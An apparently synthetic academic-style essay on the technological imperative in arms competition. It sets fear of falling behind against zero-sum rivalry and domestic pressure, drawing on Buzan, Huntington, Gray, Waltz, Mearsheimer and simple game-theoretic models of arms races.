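# The technological imperative in military competition: fear of falling behind and zero-sum rivalry

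## The question and how motives can be told apart

The technological imperative is the pressure on states to keep modernising their armed forces because technology as a whole keeps advancing, whatever any one rival does. Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, gave the idea its standard form in 1987. On this view, states at peace keep paying for new weapons because they fear falling behind. Other scholars think states mostly want to beat a particular rival, or that the pressure comes from inside the state, from laboratories, firms and armed services with something to build. The question is more urgent now because officials talk about artificial intelligence in these terms. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China", as Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*.

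Outward behaviour seldom shows whether fear or rivalry is driving a state. In the second half of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each began to load several separately aimed warheads onto a single missile, a design called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), ostensibly for their own security. Both governments may have been afraid of being the one without the new weapon. Or each may have wanted the power to destroy more of the other's missiles on the ground, and used security as a respectable justification. The political scientist Charles Glaser, in Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024), judges that both would have been more secure if neither had deployed MIRVs, because American land-based missiles became more vulnerable and Washington grew more worried. One would expect this outcome from two frightened states, but two states bent on winning could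 have produced it too.

The right policy toward a rival depends on why it is arming. Glaser contrasts "greedy" states, which want to change the existing order for reasons of nationalism, status or ideology, with insecure ones, which arm because they feel threatened. The usual prescription against a greedy state is deterrence, which means building up military advantages, showing resolve and weakening the adversary where possible. Against an insecure state, the same measures can deepen the fear that made it arm.

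### Arms races, security dilemmas and zero-sum rivalry

An arms race is rapid, competitive arming by rivals beyond routine modernisation, but it is hard to decide where routine ends. Buzan and Eric Herring call ordinary upgrading of forces "maintenance" and reserve "arms race" for states that are arming as fast as they can, or nearly so. Michael Wallace, whose 1979 definition Scharre adopts, quantified the difference. Military spending had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation; in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by 20 or 25. By Wallace's standard, adopting a new technology does not put a state in an arms race, even if the state has a competitor in mind. The distinction matters because the technological imperative could explain steady modernisation well but sudden surges poorly.

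The race metaphor has its own faults. In his introduction to *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016), Joseph Maiolo points out that, unlike athletes, arming states have no starting or finishing line. The word "race" also suggests headlong, irrational behaviour, though a build-up may be deliberate and even prudent.

Some definitions of an arms race also include a theory of motive. Samuel Huntington's influential 1958 definition has arms races "resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears", which at least allows for either motive. Wallace counts only growth that comes from military competition and excludes growth with domestic causes. Under that rule, no one could find that an arms race had domestic causes, because such growth would not count as one. It is safer to define an arms race by its speed and competitive character and to treat the motive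 as an open question.

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States have few such measures. For example, a navy large enough to protect its own country's shipping is also large enough to threaten another's. Stephen Walt, in the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022), includes alerts and new alliances among these steps, along with armaments, and describes the result as a spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

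In a security dilemma, there is an outcome that both sides would prefer to the one they get. In a zero-sum rivalry, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no agreement can leave both better off. Both sides in a military competition can lose money and safety at once, so it is not inherently zero-sum. It becomes zero-sum when governments care only about relative gains, which are how well a state does compared with its rival rather than with its own past.

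Suppose an agreement would leave state A better off by 3 units and state B better off by 5. If each state cares only about its own gain, both should sign. But A would lose 2 units relative to B, and B would gain 2 relative to A. These relative changes add up to zero under any agreement, so two governments that care only about the gap between them have nothing to negotiate. Few governments care only about the gap, and pure zero-sum rivalry is best treated as the far end of a scale.

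Fear of falling behind and zero-sum rivalry both lead a state to watch the military gap with its rival. A fearful state cares little about extending its lead once it feels safe, whereas a state in a zero-sum rivalry values every increase. Most of what follows about telling the motives apart depends on this difference.

Maiolo sets out three models of what drives arming. In the technological imperative model, states arm because science keeps producing chances to modernise that no government dares to miss. In the action-reaction model, they arm in response to what a rival builds or seems likely to build. In the domestic structure model, they arm because of pressures inside the state, such as laboratories, firms, armed services and elections. The action-reaction model describes behaviour without specifying the motive, since a government may respond to a rival's new bomber out of fear or because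 it means to win. The useful comparison for a study of motives is therefore among fear of falling behind, zero-sum rivalry and domestic pressure.

### Two kinds of fear

Fear of lag is a desire to avoid the harm of being behind. Writers often confuse two versions of it, because "behind" can mean behind the technological frontier or behind a specific rival.

A government that fears falling behind the technological frontier compares its forces with the best that anyone can build. It may have no enemy in mind, and the advance that worries it may come from an ally, a neutral country or civilian industry. Jervis gives a reason for such caution. No government can bind its successors, so a state that is content today may become dissatisfied under new leaders or in new circumstances. Because weapons take years to develop, a defence ministry that waits for an enemy to appear may start too late.

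A government that fears a named rival compares itself with that rival's forces and plans. It wants to know how many of the new missiles the rival has, how well they work and when more will arrive.

If the rival's programme collapses, a government that feared the rival can relax, but one that feared falling behind the technological frontier has learned only that one competitor failed to reach it. If a firm in a third country makes the breakthrough, a government that measures itself against the frontier must respond because the frontier has moved, while one that measures itself against its rival needs to respond only if the rival is likely to acquire the technology.

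Fear of falling behind a rival is easily confused with fear of falling behind the technological frontier when the rival is also the world's technological leader, because catching up with either means buying the same things. Only fear of falling behind the frontier is the technological imperative in the strict sense. Fear of a specific rival belongs with the action-reaction model and feeds the security dilemma. Evidence that a government was afraid is therefore not enough to support the technological imperative.

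### Four tests

Four tests bear on the motive, and each looks at something a government does when its options diverge.

The simplest test is what the state measures itself against when it decides how much to build. Planning papers usually contain a yardstick, which might be the state of the art, a rival's fleet, or a ratio of superiority over that fleet. A second test is how a government reacts when it learns that its rival is further behind than it had believed. This news ought to calm a state that feared the rival. A third test is whether the state will hold its rival back at its own expense, for example by giving up trade or by spending money to deny the rival materials and machines. A state that only wants to keep up has better uses for the money.

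The last test is whether the state will accept a mutual limit that it can verify. Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, that is, of holding back while the other side does not. A frightened state will therefore turn down a limit it cannot check, so its refusal is not evidence of whether it wanted to win.

| Test | Fear of lag | Zero-sum rivalry | Domestic pressure |
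| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does the state measure itself against? | The frontier, or the rival's actual forces | The rival, and the size of the lead over it | Whichever comparison supports the programme |
| Does it slow when the rival proves to be behind? | Yes, if it feared the rival; no, if it feared the frontier | No, it tries to widen the lead | No, the programme finds a new justification |
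| Does it pay to hold the rival back? | Not as a rule | Yes, even at a cost to itself | Only where some firm or service benefits |
| Does it accept a mutual limit it can verify? | Yes, if the limit covers everyone it fears | Only a limit that favours it | Only where the limit spares favoured programmes |

No single row is enough to identify a state's motive. A state that keeps building after its rival has stumbled may be trying to keep up with the technological frontier, extend its lead or keep its shipyards in work. If it accepts losses of its own to make the rival fail, it is more likely trying to extend its lead than to keep up with the frontier, because crippling one competitor does not stop technology from advancing elsewhere. Domestic pressure is easiest to detect by looking at which programmes survive a change of threat and who lobbied for them.

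Whether a state accepts limits also depends on who takes part. A treaty with one rival can satisfy a state that fears only that rival, but a state that fears falling behind the technological frontier has reason to hesitate if other countries or private firms could keep developing the technology. An observer who overlooks this could mistake the hesitation for ambition.

### Where the tests can mislead

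A frightened state may also try to hold its rival back. Herz wrote in 1950 that states in search of safety are "driven to acquire more and more power", as Glaser recalls. Jervis adds that even a state that would prefer to keep things as they are may seize resources or territory, because no higher authority can guarantee its supplies. Historians ask whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a weakening position. Jervis finds the question partly misleading, because attack seemed so much stronger than defence that war looked like the best way to do both.

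When a government believes that coming second would be fatal, its willingness to hold a rival back is weak evidence of zero-sum rivalry, because fear alone could lead it to do the same. It helps a little to look at when the government obstructs its rival, what it sacrifices to do so, and whether it would accept a deal to stop. Fear is a likely motive if the government starts only when the gap is closing and would stop in exchange for a limit it could verify. Fear explains its behavior poorly if it makes real sacrifices to obstruct a rival that is far behind and rejects such a deal.

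Leaders also misstate their motives. "We must not fall behind" sounds better to the public and to the rival than "we want to dominate". A service that wants new aircraft will find a threat to justify them to the finance ministry. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour gives a reliable basis for judging its intentions. If he is right, all four tests are in doubt. The point is contested, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to him in *Correspondence*, in the same journal. Rosato's argument also applies most strongly to a government that has to judge a rival now and guess at its future intentions. A historian who reads the rival's files fifty years later has an easier task, though not a trivial one.

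Governments' accounts of each other's ambitions need even more caution, because they will tend to exaggerate rivalry and understate fear. Glaser and Andrew Kydd explored how a state that builds an extra margin of protection can look greedy to a rival that thinks the margin excessive. Glaser's example is the American "pivot" to Asia under President Obama. China believed that the US forces already in the region were sufficient for their stated purposes, so it saw the decision to send more as hostile.

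Motives also mix. Glaser thinks that many states are both greedy and insecure, and suggests that Russia invaded Ukraine both because it believes Ukraine should be Russian and because it felt threatened by NATO's expansion. Domestic pressure mixes with fear as well. Jervis notes that where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake, even states content with the existing order find it especially hard to cooperate. The mix can also change over time. Maiolo separates why arms races begin from what keeps them going, and a programme that began out of fear may well continue because of the contracts it provides. It therefore makes more sense to apply the tests to particular decisions than to a whole competition.

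### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Formal models, which represent each side's choices and payoffs mathematically, show what a government with a given motive would do, but not which governments had that motive. Experiments come closer to isolating a motive because the researcher sets the stakes and can change one thing at a time, but participants play for small sums or answer questions about imaginary crises.

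Statistics can show whether states' spending moves with a rival's across many cases. Maiolo reports, however, that quantitative work during the Cold War lacked comparable figures on military budgets and weapons production, and had too few arms races to support reliable models. A more basic problem for the study of motive is that a budget rising in step with a rival's would look the same whether the finance minister was afraid or ambitious.

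Archives provide the closest evidence of what officials thought, and Maiolo believes that the opening of many of them since the Cold War has changed the field more than any other development. A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted by Jervis, shows both their value and their limits. In it, the army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain a "defensive" advantage if it alone built a railway, and Russia would gain an "offensive" one if it alone did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving or worsening its position. The army recommended building because Britain would be much worse off if Russia built alone.

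The memorandum records officials' fear of a named rival. They were writing in private and had no public to persuade, yet they still called their own advantage defensive and the other side's offensive. They never mentioned that neither country might build. The memorandum is good evidence of which country Britain was comparing itself with, but it doesn't show whether Britain would have accepted a mutual limit.

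While a competition is still under way, government files are closed, so researchers must rely on public statements, budgets and policies. Statements are easy to make, and governments choose them for their effect on voters, allies and the rival. Conduct is more informative when it requires a sacrifice, such as giving up export revenue to slow a rival or opening a government's own sites to foreign inspectors.

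## Theories of why states keep modernising their weapons

Buzan set out the technological imperative in *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987), a textbook on military technology and international relations. He added it to the action-reaction and domestic structure models because he thought they left something out. Rivalry can explain why a government wants a better weapon than its neighbour has, and domestic pressure can explain why it buys from a particular firm, but neither explains why better weapons keep becoming possible, whether or not a country has dangerous enemies.

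### Buzan's argument step by step

Buzan starts from the fact that civil and military technology share one base. An industry that builds airliners has most of the skills it needs to build bombers, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for warheads. The overlap is at least as large in artificial intelligence, which firms develop mainly for civilian customers. A government that wanted weapons to stop improving would have to hold back much of its civil economy.

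The shared technological base advances as researchers build on each other's results, firms compete to sell better products, and knowledge crosses borders. Armed forces fund some of this work, but much of it would continue without their money. A single defence ministry can do little to change the overall pace, so it has to plan around it.

Because technology keeps improving, no state can be sure that its weapons will stay effective. A tank that can withstand today's missiles may be vulnerable to the ones on sale in fifteen years, whoever buys them. Governments often discover this only in a war, when it is too late to design a replacement.

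States build permanent research establishments to find whatever might make existing weapons obsolete before foreign scientists do. This research alarms other states, because a government that sees its neighbour test a new missile can't easily tell whether the neighbour is guarding against a surprise or preparing one. It therefore has reason to enlarge its own laboratories, which add to the technological advance that caused the anxiety. In Buzan's account, some of the pressure on the two states comes from technology, although from outside they seem only to be reacting to each other.

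Buzan holds that states have to keep up with the leading edge of technology "as much" as with one another. This gives technology and rivals equal weight, which is a weaker claim than saying that states arm mainly for fear of falling behind the leading edge. He is also describing the conditions that states face more than the motives of their ministers. A minister might order a new fighter out of fear, or because the air staff always asks for one when the old type reaches a certain age, and either would fit the model.

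### Racing and maintaining the status quo

Buzan uses the term "arms dynamic" for all the pressures that lead states to acquire armed forces and to change their size and equipment. An arms race is the most intense form of this dynamic. Maintenance of the military status quo, in which states renew their forces without trying to change their relative positions, is the least intense.

When technology changes slowly, maintaining a force is easy to tell apart from expanding it. Huntington (1958) points out in *Arms Races* that a sailing ship of 1850 was not fundamentally different from one of 1650, and that a ship built in a few months could serve for most of a century. A navy could keep its place by replacing old ships with similar ones, and if it began to build more than it needed for replacement, other states could count the extra ships.

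Fast innovation removes this signal. Suppose an air force has 400 aircraft and replaces 20 of them each year, one for one. If the new type flies twice as far as the old, then after ten years half the fleet can reach cities that used to be out of range. The air force is no larger, and its commanders may sincerely believe that they have only kept it up to date, but the neighbour whose cities are now within range will see a build-up. If the neighbour responds by buying interceptors, the air force can cite them when it asks for faster replacement, and maintenance has begun to turn into an arms race that neither side chose.

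New weapons on both sides are therefore poor evidence of an arms race. Spending is a somewhat better guide, which is why Wallace's 10 per cent threshold is attractive. But spending can also mislead, because each generation of a weapon tends to cost more than the last, and a state may have to spend more each year just to maintain its military strength.

### How action-reaction and domestic pressure fit in

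In the action-reaction model, a state arms in response to a rival's weapons. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson put the model into equations before the Second World War. The state can respond with the same kind of weapon or a different one, such as anti-aircraft guns against bombers, and it can do so at once or years later.

Buzan treats the three models as complementary. The state of technology limits which weapons a government can respond with, and a rival gives it a reason to modernise quickly. A government that is only keeping up with the technological frontier can decide when to buy, and can skip a generation of aircraft or buy a handful to learn on. It has much less freedom if a hostile neighbour already flies the new type.

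The domestic structure model gained support during the Cold War, when American and Soviet programmes often seemed to follow their own schedules rather than respond to each other. In this model, a long rivalry leads states to set up organisations to develop and acquire weapons, and those organisations then sustain themselves.

States modernise their weapons partly to keep arms manufacturers in work. James Kurth, an American political scientist, observed in 1973 that when a large aerospace production line was about to finish one military contract, the Pentagon usually gave it another for a similar weapon. Lockheed went from the Polaris submarine missile to its successor, Poseidon, and Boeing from one version of the Minuteman missile to the next. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative. Officials wanted to keep skilled teams that they might need later, and members of Congress wanted to protect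 jobs.

Service traditions also influence which weapons states choose. Pilots run most air forces and tend to favour piloted aircraft. Navies have often kept large surface ships when submarines or missiles might have done the same work more cheaply.

Election campaigns also raise fears of falling behind. In the 1960 American presidential election, John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. Armed services have their own reasons to raise such fears. According to Huntington, in 1914 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, and the French believed that the German army had 134,000 more men than theirs, although the two sides agreed about the size of other countries' forces.

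Domestic bargaining can also settle details that appear to be based on strategy. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, gives the example of President Carter's plan to deploy 200 MX missiles, a large land-based type, and hide them among 4,600 shelters. Officials justified the plan by the Soviet threat, but the number of missiles was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who did not want a force too obviously capable of a first strike on Soviet missile silos.

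The domestic structure model and the technological imperative both offer explanations for weapons laboratories. In the domestic structure model, a laboratory is an interest group that invents needs to fill. In Buzan's account, it is also sensible insurance against surprise. Many states with hardly any arms industry still replace their aircraft and radars as the world standard rises. Domestic laboratories cannot be pressing them to do so, but their own officers or foreign salesmen may be, so even these cases do not establish that fear of falling behind is a cause.

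### Earlier versions of the argument

Huntington connected the momentum of technology with arming before Buzan did, writing in 1958 that in an arms race "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary". He was describing action-reaction between two rivals, in which each side responds to what the other is likely to do, although the line could pass for a summary of the technological imperative when quoted alone. The weaker side has good reason to try a new weapon, because it devalues the older weapons in which the stronger side has its lead. The stronger side can anticipate this, so its safest course is to introduce the weapon first. Huntington thought that Soviet conduct had vindicated the American decision to build a hydrogen bomb on these grounds.

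Huntington distinguished absolute goals, which a state sets without regard to other states' forces, from relative goals, which it sets in response to them. Britain, for example, measured its battleships against foreign fleets but based its number of cruisers on the needs of its empire. He argued that arms races would be impossible if every state had absolute goals, because each would build without regard to the others. He suspected that most states that claimed absolute needs were either hiding a desire for superiority from their rivals or hiding the need to compete from themselves. He would probably have been just as suspicious of a government that claimed only to be keeping up with technology.

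Huntington also denied that there could be a "general" arms race among many powers. When several states armed at once, he thought, either their programmes were not responses to one another or each pair of enemies was running its own race. In Buzan's model, however, many countries can keep arming together without any two of them being enemies, if they all measure themselves against the frontier and laboratories in many states push it outward. The frontier is then an unusual absolute goal, because states move it by trying to reach it. Huntington's essay contains a possible example of arming without a rival. He notes that the expansion of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s apparently had nothing to do with any other power's actions, though shipbuilders and naval enthusiasts at home might explain it as well as the frontier does.

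Huntington wrote that states in an arms race constantly worry that the opponent will make a breakthrough, but that this worry had "virtually no basis in recent experience". Separate teams working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. Turning a design into a large stock of weapons also takes so long that the second state can start its own programme before the first has gained much from its lead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Huntington put the Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb at only ten months. The ten-month figure favours his argument, since the first Soviet test of a full two-stage bomb came in 1955, three years after the American one. More importantly, his evidence comes mostly from pairs of leading powers. A country with weaker laboratories can't assume that its scientists will find the answer in time, so its fear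 of falling behind may be reasonable.

By the 1970s some writers had shifted their attention from the rival states to the institutions that produced the weapons. The physicist Harvey Brooks wrote about these institutions in *The Military Innovation System and the Qualitative Arms Race* (1975). Three years later Deborah Shapley, a reporter for the journal *Science*, popularised the phrase "technology creep". Engineers kept making small improvements to the guidance of long-range missiles, and each looked like routine upkeep. Together the improvements made the missiles accurate enough to destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos. This capability had large strategic consequences but had received far less debate than a new weapon would have. Marek Thee, a peace researcher in Oslo, developed the theme in a 1986 book, and in *Military Technology* (1989) he argued that new weapons technology both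 fuels arms races and makes it harder to limit them by agreement.

### Whether politics can control technology

Missile accuracy, Shapley's example of creep, became the critics' best counterexample. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 history of missile guidance, MacKenzie argues that greater accuracy depended on people wanting it and persuading others to pay for it, and was not a natural or inevitable result of technological change. The US Air Force pressed for precision because it wanted to hit military targets, while the US Navy accepted less because it at first intended its submarine missiles mainly for cities. The engineers who believed that accuracy would keep improving were right partly because their belief attracted the money for the improvements.

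MacKenzie compares missiles with civil airliners, which used the same basic kind of guidance. It works out a craft's position by measuring the craft's own movements. Once the guidance was accurate enough for airlines, they asked for lower cost and greater reliability, and manufacturers worked on those instead. If accuracy improved regardless of what customers wanted, it should have kept improving in airliners as well as missiles.

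This is strong evidence against the idea that a technology can develop in only one direction, but weaker evidence against Buzan's point about uncertainty. Once one state has accurate missiles, its neighbours have to worry about their silos, even if the accuracy resulted from political decisions.

Judith Reppy, a specialist on military research at Cornell University, criticised Buzan directly in *The Technological Imperative in Strategic Thought* (1990). By her account, Buzan holds that technological change constantly upsets attempts to reach a stable balance, and that states cannot escape the security dilemma because civilian advances will always end up in weapons. Reppy replies that new technology results from social and political choices and is therefore open to political control. Military research, for example, exists on its present scale because governments decided, year after year, to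 pay for it to get the weapons it produces.

Buzan and Reppy can both be right, because they are describing different actors. A single middle-sized state cannot stop the technological frontier from advancing, even if it cuts its own research budget to nothing. The leading powers, however, can partly choose how fast it advances if they act together. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union paid for most of the world's military research, and they could have slowed much of it by agreement. Reppy's objection therefore weakens Buzan's pessimism about a way out of the competition more than his account of why a state on its own keeps modernising. It also means that a great power cannot use the technological imperative to justify modernising as readily as a small one can, since its own spending creates much of the pressure.

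Buzan moved some way towards his critics when he and Eric Herring rewrote the book and dropped much of its determinism. In *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, Buzan and Herring (1998) argue that the arms dynamic dramatically shapes the context and possibilities of world politics but does not directly determine what happens. On this view, a new weapon changes what governments can do and what they have to worry about, but governments still decide how to respond.

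The historian Steven Walton writes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) that military historians have mostly avoided the debate over technological determinism and can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. For instance, a historian who writes that the machine gun "led to" trench warfare leaves out the generals who decided how to use it.

### Competition as a filter

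Few people call themselves technological determinists. The political scientist Allan Dafoe reviewed 60 works on the subject, taking the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest in each of three leading journals on technology and society. He concluded that writers mostly use the term to dismiss other people's positions. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe defended a version of determinism that does not require technology to have a will or logic of its own.

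Dafoe's theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, relies on selection. Groups adopt technologies for many reasons, including fashion, religion and the interests of their leaders. Some of these technologies bring a large military or economic advantage. Groups that adopt them tend to grow, conquer others or attract imitators, while those that refuse tend to fall behind and sometimes disappear. After enough rounds of competition, most surviving groups have the effective technology, whatever their original reasons for adopting it.

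The explanation for why states modernise their weapons therefore depends on the scale of the study. Suppose ten states begin with ten different rifles, each chosen for local reasons, and after a century of wars nine of them use much the same kind. A historian who studies one army's decision will find budget disputes and officers who resist change, just as MacKenzie found politics in missile guidance, while one who studies all ten states over the century will find that most converged on the rifle that worked. Dafoe accepts that there may be truth in both accounts.

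Dafoe's argument explains how there could be relentless pressure to modernise even though people make every decision along the way, but it reveals little about their motives. Selection favours states that modernise, whatever their reasons. A ruler who buys cannon for fear of falling behind and one who buys them to conquer his neighbours will both be favoured. So even if most surviving states have modern weapons, that is not evidence that their governments were afraid.

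Military competition filters out poorly armed states fastest when wars are frequent and losers disappear, but outright conquest has been rare since 1945. A state that keeps obsolete weapons is now more likely to lose influence than to cease to exist. Most of the convergence in states' weapons must therefore come through imitation. Governments then have to judge which foreign weapons are worth having, and service traditions and domestic politics again have considerable influence on the choice.

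### The realist case for rivalry

Realists explain international politics by the competition for power and security among states with no government above them. Like Dafoe, they are interested in competition, but they give more weight to who the competitors are. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that contending states copy the military innovations of the most capable among them, so the great powers' weapons come to look alike. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major powers of continental Europe copied its military staff system, and so did Japan. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz took as a sign that they stood outside the immediate arena of competition.

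This example distinguishes Waltz's theory from the technological imperative. If states modernise to keep up with the best practice anywhere, Britain and America should have copied the Prussian staff system too. They held back because no continental army was threatening them directly, which suggests that states look first at those who could hurt them. But this is only one case, and it concerns a form of organisation, which does not make existing rifles obsolete. Britain and America did adopt the period's new rifles and artillery.

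In Waltz's theory, states are mostly defensive and want to keep their positions. They copy their competitors because they fear them and expect to suffer for being different.

John Mearsheimer goes further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that no authority stands above states, that great powers always have some ability to attack one another, that none can be certain of the others' intentions, and that all of them want to survive and act rationally to that end. He concludes that a great power should gain as much power over its rivals as it can, because the strongest state in a region is the safest. He expects it to copy successful weapons, as Waltz says, but also to try to invent its own, because imitation alone never puts a state ahead. He also expects it to want nuclear superiority if it can get it.

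If Mearsheimer is right, a state that fears for its survival can act as if its aim were to win a zero-sum rivalry. A state that followed his advice would keep building weapons after its rival had fallen behind, and it would spend resources to hold the rival back if that widened the lead. He argues that great powers are afraid even when they are ahead, because a lead may not last.

Other realists doubt that superiority makes a state safer. If a lead frightens the rival into building more weapons, the leading state ends up facing a larger threat. Mearsheimer's argument is strongest where a state can gain a lasting advantage before its rival can respond. Huntington thought this was rare when technology was changing quickly, because each new weapon restarts the competition and tends to bring the two sides level again.

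It is also hard to tell whether states offer to limit arms to preserve an advantage or because they fear falling behind. Huntington regarded most disarmament proposals as moves in the arms race, in which the stronger side proposes a freeze that would preserve its lead and the weaker side proposes equality. He cites Russia, which had the largest army in Europe when it proposed in 1899 that states stop increasing their military budgets for five years. But Russian ministers were also worried about the cost of matching Austria's new quick-firing guns. Russia was ahead in men and behind in artillery, so either motive could explain its proposal.

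Gray, a strategist who thought American policy too relaxed about Soviet power, argued that politics caused arms races. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other, he wrote in 1982, because geopolitics and ideology had made them enemies. He concluded that arms control could achieve little on its own, because it did not resolve the underlying political conflict.

Gray also found little evidence that states responded to each other's weapons programme by programme. A major weapon took about ten years to design and bring into service, so a government could seldom design one to counter a specific programme on the other side. Soviet planners in the early 1980s could not settle on a way to counter the MX missile because the United States had not decided how to deploy it. In Gray's view, the Soviet Union did respond to the general level of American effort and to the tactical details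 of particular weapons, but its major programmes mostly followed its own five-year plans. Wohlstetter (1974) had already disputed the related idea that American overestimates of the Soviet Union drove American arming.

American spending, by contrast, rose in surges, and Gray connected each surge with a political shock: the invasion of South Korea in 1950, the missile gap of 1957 to 1961 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. He argued that voters respond to dramatic events but not to annual briefings about marginal Soviet improvements. The pattern is hard to reconcile with steady pressure from advancing technology, which should have produced steadier budgets. The missile gap fits his argument less well, however, because that alarm was largely set off by the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, which frightened Americans because it suggested that they had fallen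 behind in technology.

Soviet conduct fits Gray's thesis less well than American conduct does. By his account, Soviet military spending under Leonid Brezhnev grew by roughly 4 per cent a year after inflation, about as fast as the economy, whether American budgets were rising or falling. The armed forces made small improvements throughout, every year. A state under Buzan's technological imperative would behave much like this, but so would a planned economy determined to keep its weapon designers employed. Gray saw inertia behind the pattern, along with "paranoid fears" and a general belief that more military power is always useful. He acknowledged that there was almost no direct evidence of the motives behind individual Soviet programmes, and that both he and his opponents usually had to infer them from the weapons. He described the Soviet Union as running in the arms race while the United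 States jogged, although growth of 4 per cent a year is too slow to count as racing by Wallace's standard.

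## What formal models say about fear and rivalry

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why it is hard to infer a state's motives from its weapons. Suppose two states each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. A state's payoff, a number for how much it values the result, is R if both hold back, P if both build, T if only that state builds, and S if only the other does.

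A state can have two reasons to build. If its rival builds, holding back would leave it worse off by P − S, the fear component. If its rival holds back, building would leave it better off by T − R, the temptation component.

### Three games in which both states may build

Game theorists call the first game a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare. With R = 4, P = 2, T = 3 and S = 0, the fear component is 2 and the temptation component is −1, so a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too.

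The state still has to guess what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average and building is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. The state holds back if 4q is at least 2 + q, which requires q to be at least 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back will therefore build the weapon, even though it would prefer that neither side had it.

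Raising T from 3 to 5 while keeping the other payoffs the same turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND, an American research institute, devised in 1950. The fear component is still 2, but the temptation component is now 1. Building is worth 2 + 3q and not building is worth 4q. The first is larger whatever q is, so the state always builds. Both states do this and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if neither had built.

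In a zero-sum game with R = P = 0, T = 3 and S = −3, each state again builds regardless of what it expects the other to do. The fear and temptation components are both 3. They must be equal because what one state gains by building alone is what the other loses by holding back alone. Fear of falling behind and the desire to lead can differ in size only where both states could gain from restraint.

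Fear can also start a race without any temptation. If S in the stag hunt is lowered from 0 to −6, being left behind becomes a disaster. The state is no more ambitious than before and still likes mutual restraint best, but it now holds back only if it believes the chance that its rival will do the same is at least 8/9. Few governments are that confident of an enemy's restraint.

| Game | R | P | T | S | Fear component | Temptation component | When the state holds back |
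| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | If the rival's restraint is at least 2/3 likely |
| Stag hunt with a disastrous lag | 4 | 2 | 3 | −6 | 8 | −1 | If the rival's restraint is at least 8/9 likely |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Never |
| Zero-sum game | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | Never |

When the temptation component is negative, the threshold is fear / (fear − temptation), which is 2/(2 + 1) in the first row and 8/(8 + 1) in the second.

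Both states may build in any of these games, so observing that two rivals are building is not enough to establish why. Their attitude to a limit on building is more informative. In the stag hunt, a state that can see its rival comply will sign a limit and keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it will also sign, because 4 is better than 2, but it will cheat if it can do so unnoticed, so inspectors would have to catch it before it gained the payoff of 5. In the zero-sum game, neither state gains from even a perfectly verified limit, since both get 0 with or without it.

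A state's willingness to sign therefore counts against zero-sum rivalry, but it doesn't show whether the state is only afraid or also tempted. How the state acts when it is sure that its rival is holding back would show this, but governments are seldom sure of that.

### What can pass for temptation

A positive temptation component need not reflect ambition. Suppose that third countries and civilian firms keep advancing the technological frontier, so that a state that holds back loses 2 units whatever its rival does. In the first stag hunt, R falls from 4 to 2 and S from 0 to −2. The temptation component rises from −1 to 1 and the fear component from 2 to 4. In this case, which is the technological imperative in the strict sense, a state with no wish to beat anyone builds even if it is certain that its rival will not.

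Domestic pressure changes the payoffs in the same way. If pressure from an arms manufacturer or an air force makes building worth 2 units more to the government whatever the rival does, T rises to 5 and P to 4. The temptation and fear components are again 1 and 4. In both cases R equals P, so a limit that binds only the two rivals would leave the state no better off than if both built. An observer could not tell from the state's choices in this game whether it was building to keep up with the frontier, to support its shipyards or to win.

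The payoffs in these models are also invented. Experimenters can set the payoffs for their players, but no government publishes its own, and each has to guess its rival's. A state that is playing a stag hunt but believes its rival is playing a prisoner's dilemma will build weapons, and the rival may then take this as proof of hostility.

### When rivals can watch each other's progress

Weapons take years to develop, and a model in which each state chooses only once cannot show a state slowing down when its rival has a setback. Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races*, a 1999 article in *International Organization*, models the search for better weapons as a race with several stages, so a state's research effort can depend on how far ahead or behind it is. This approach is simplest if both sides can see the gap, an assumption that fits secret programmes poorly.

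Models that divide a race into stages can show whether a state slows down when it learns that its rival is behind, but slowing down doesn't necessarily mean the state was afraid. A state that only wants to win a prize may also slow down, because once its rival can't catch up, more effort barely improves its own chance of winning. Slowing down is good evidence of fear only if a larger lead would still have been worth something to the state.

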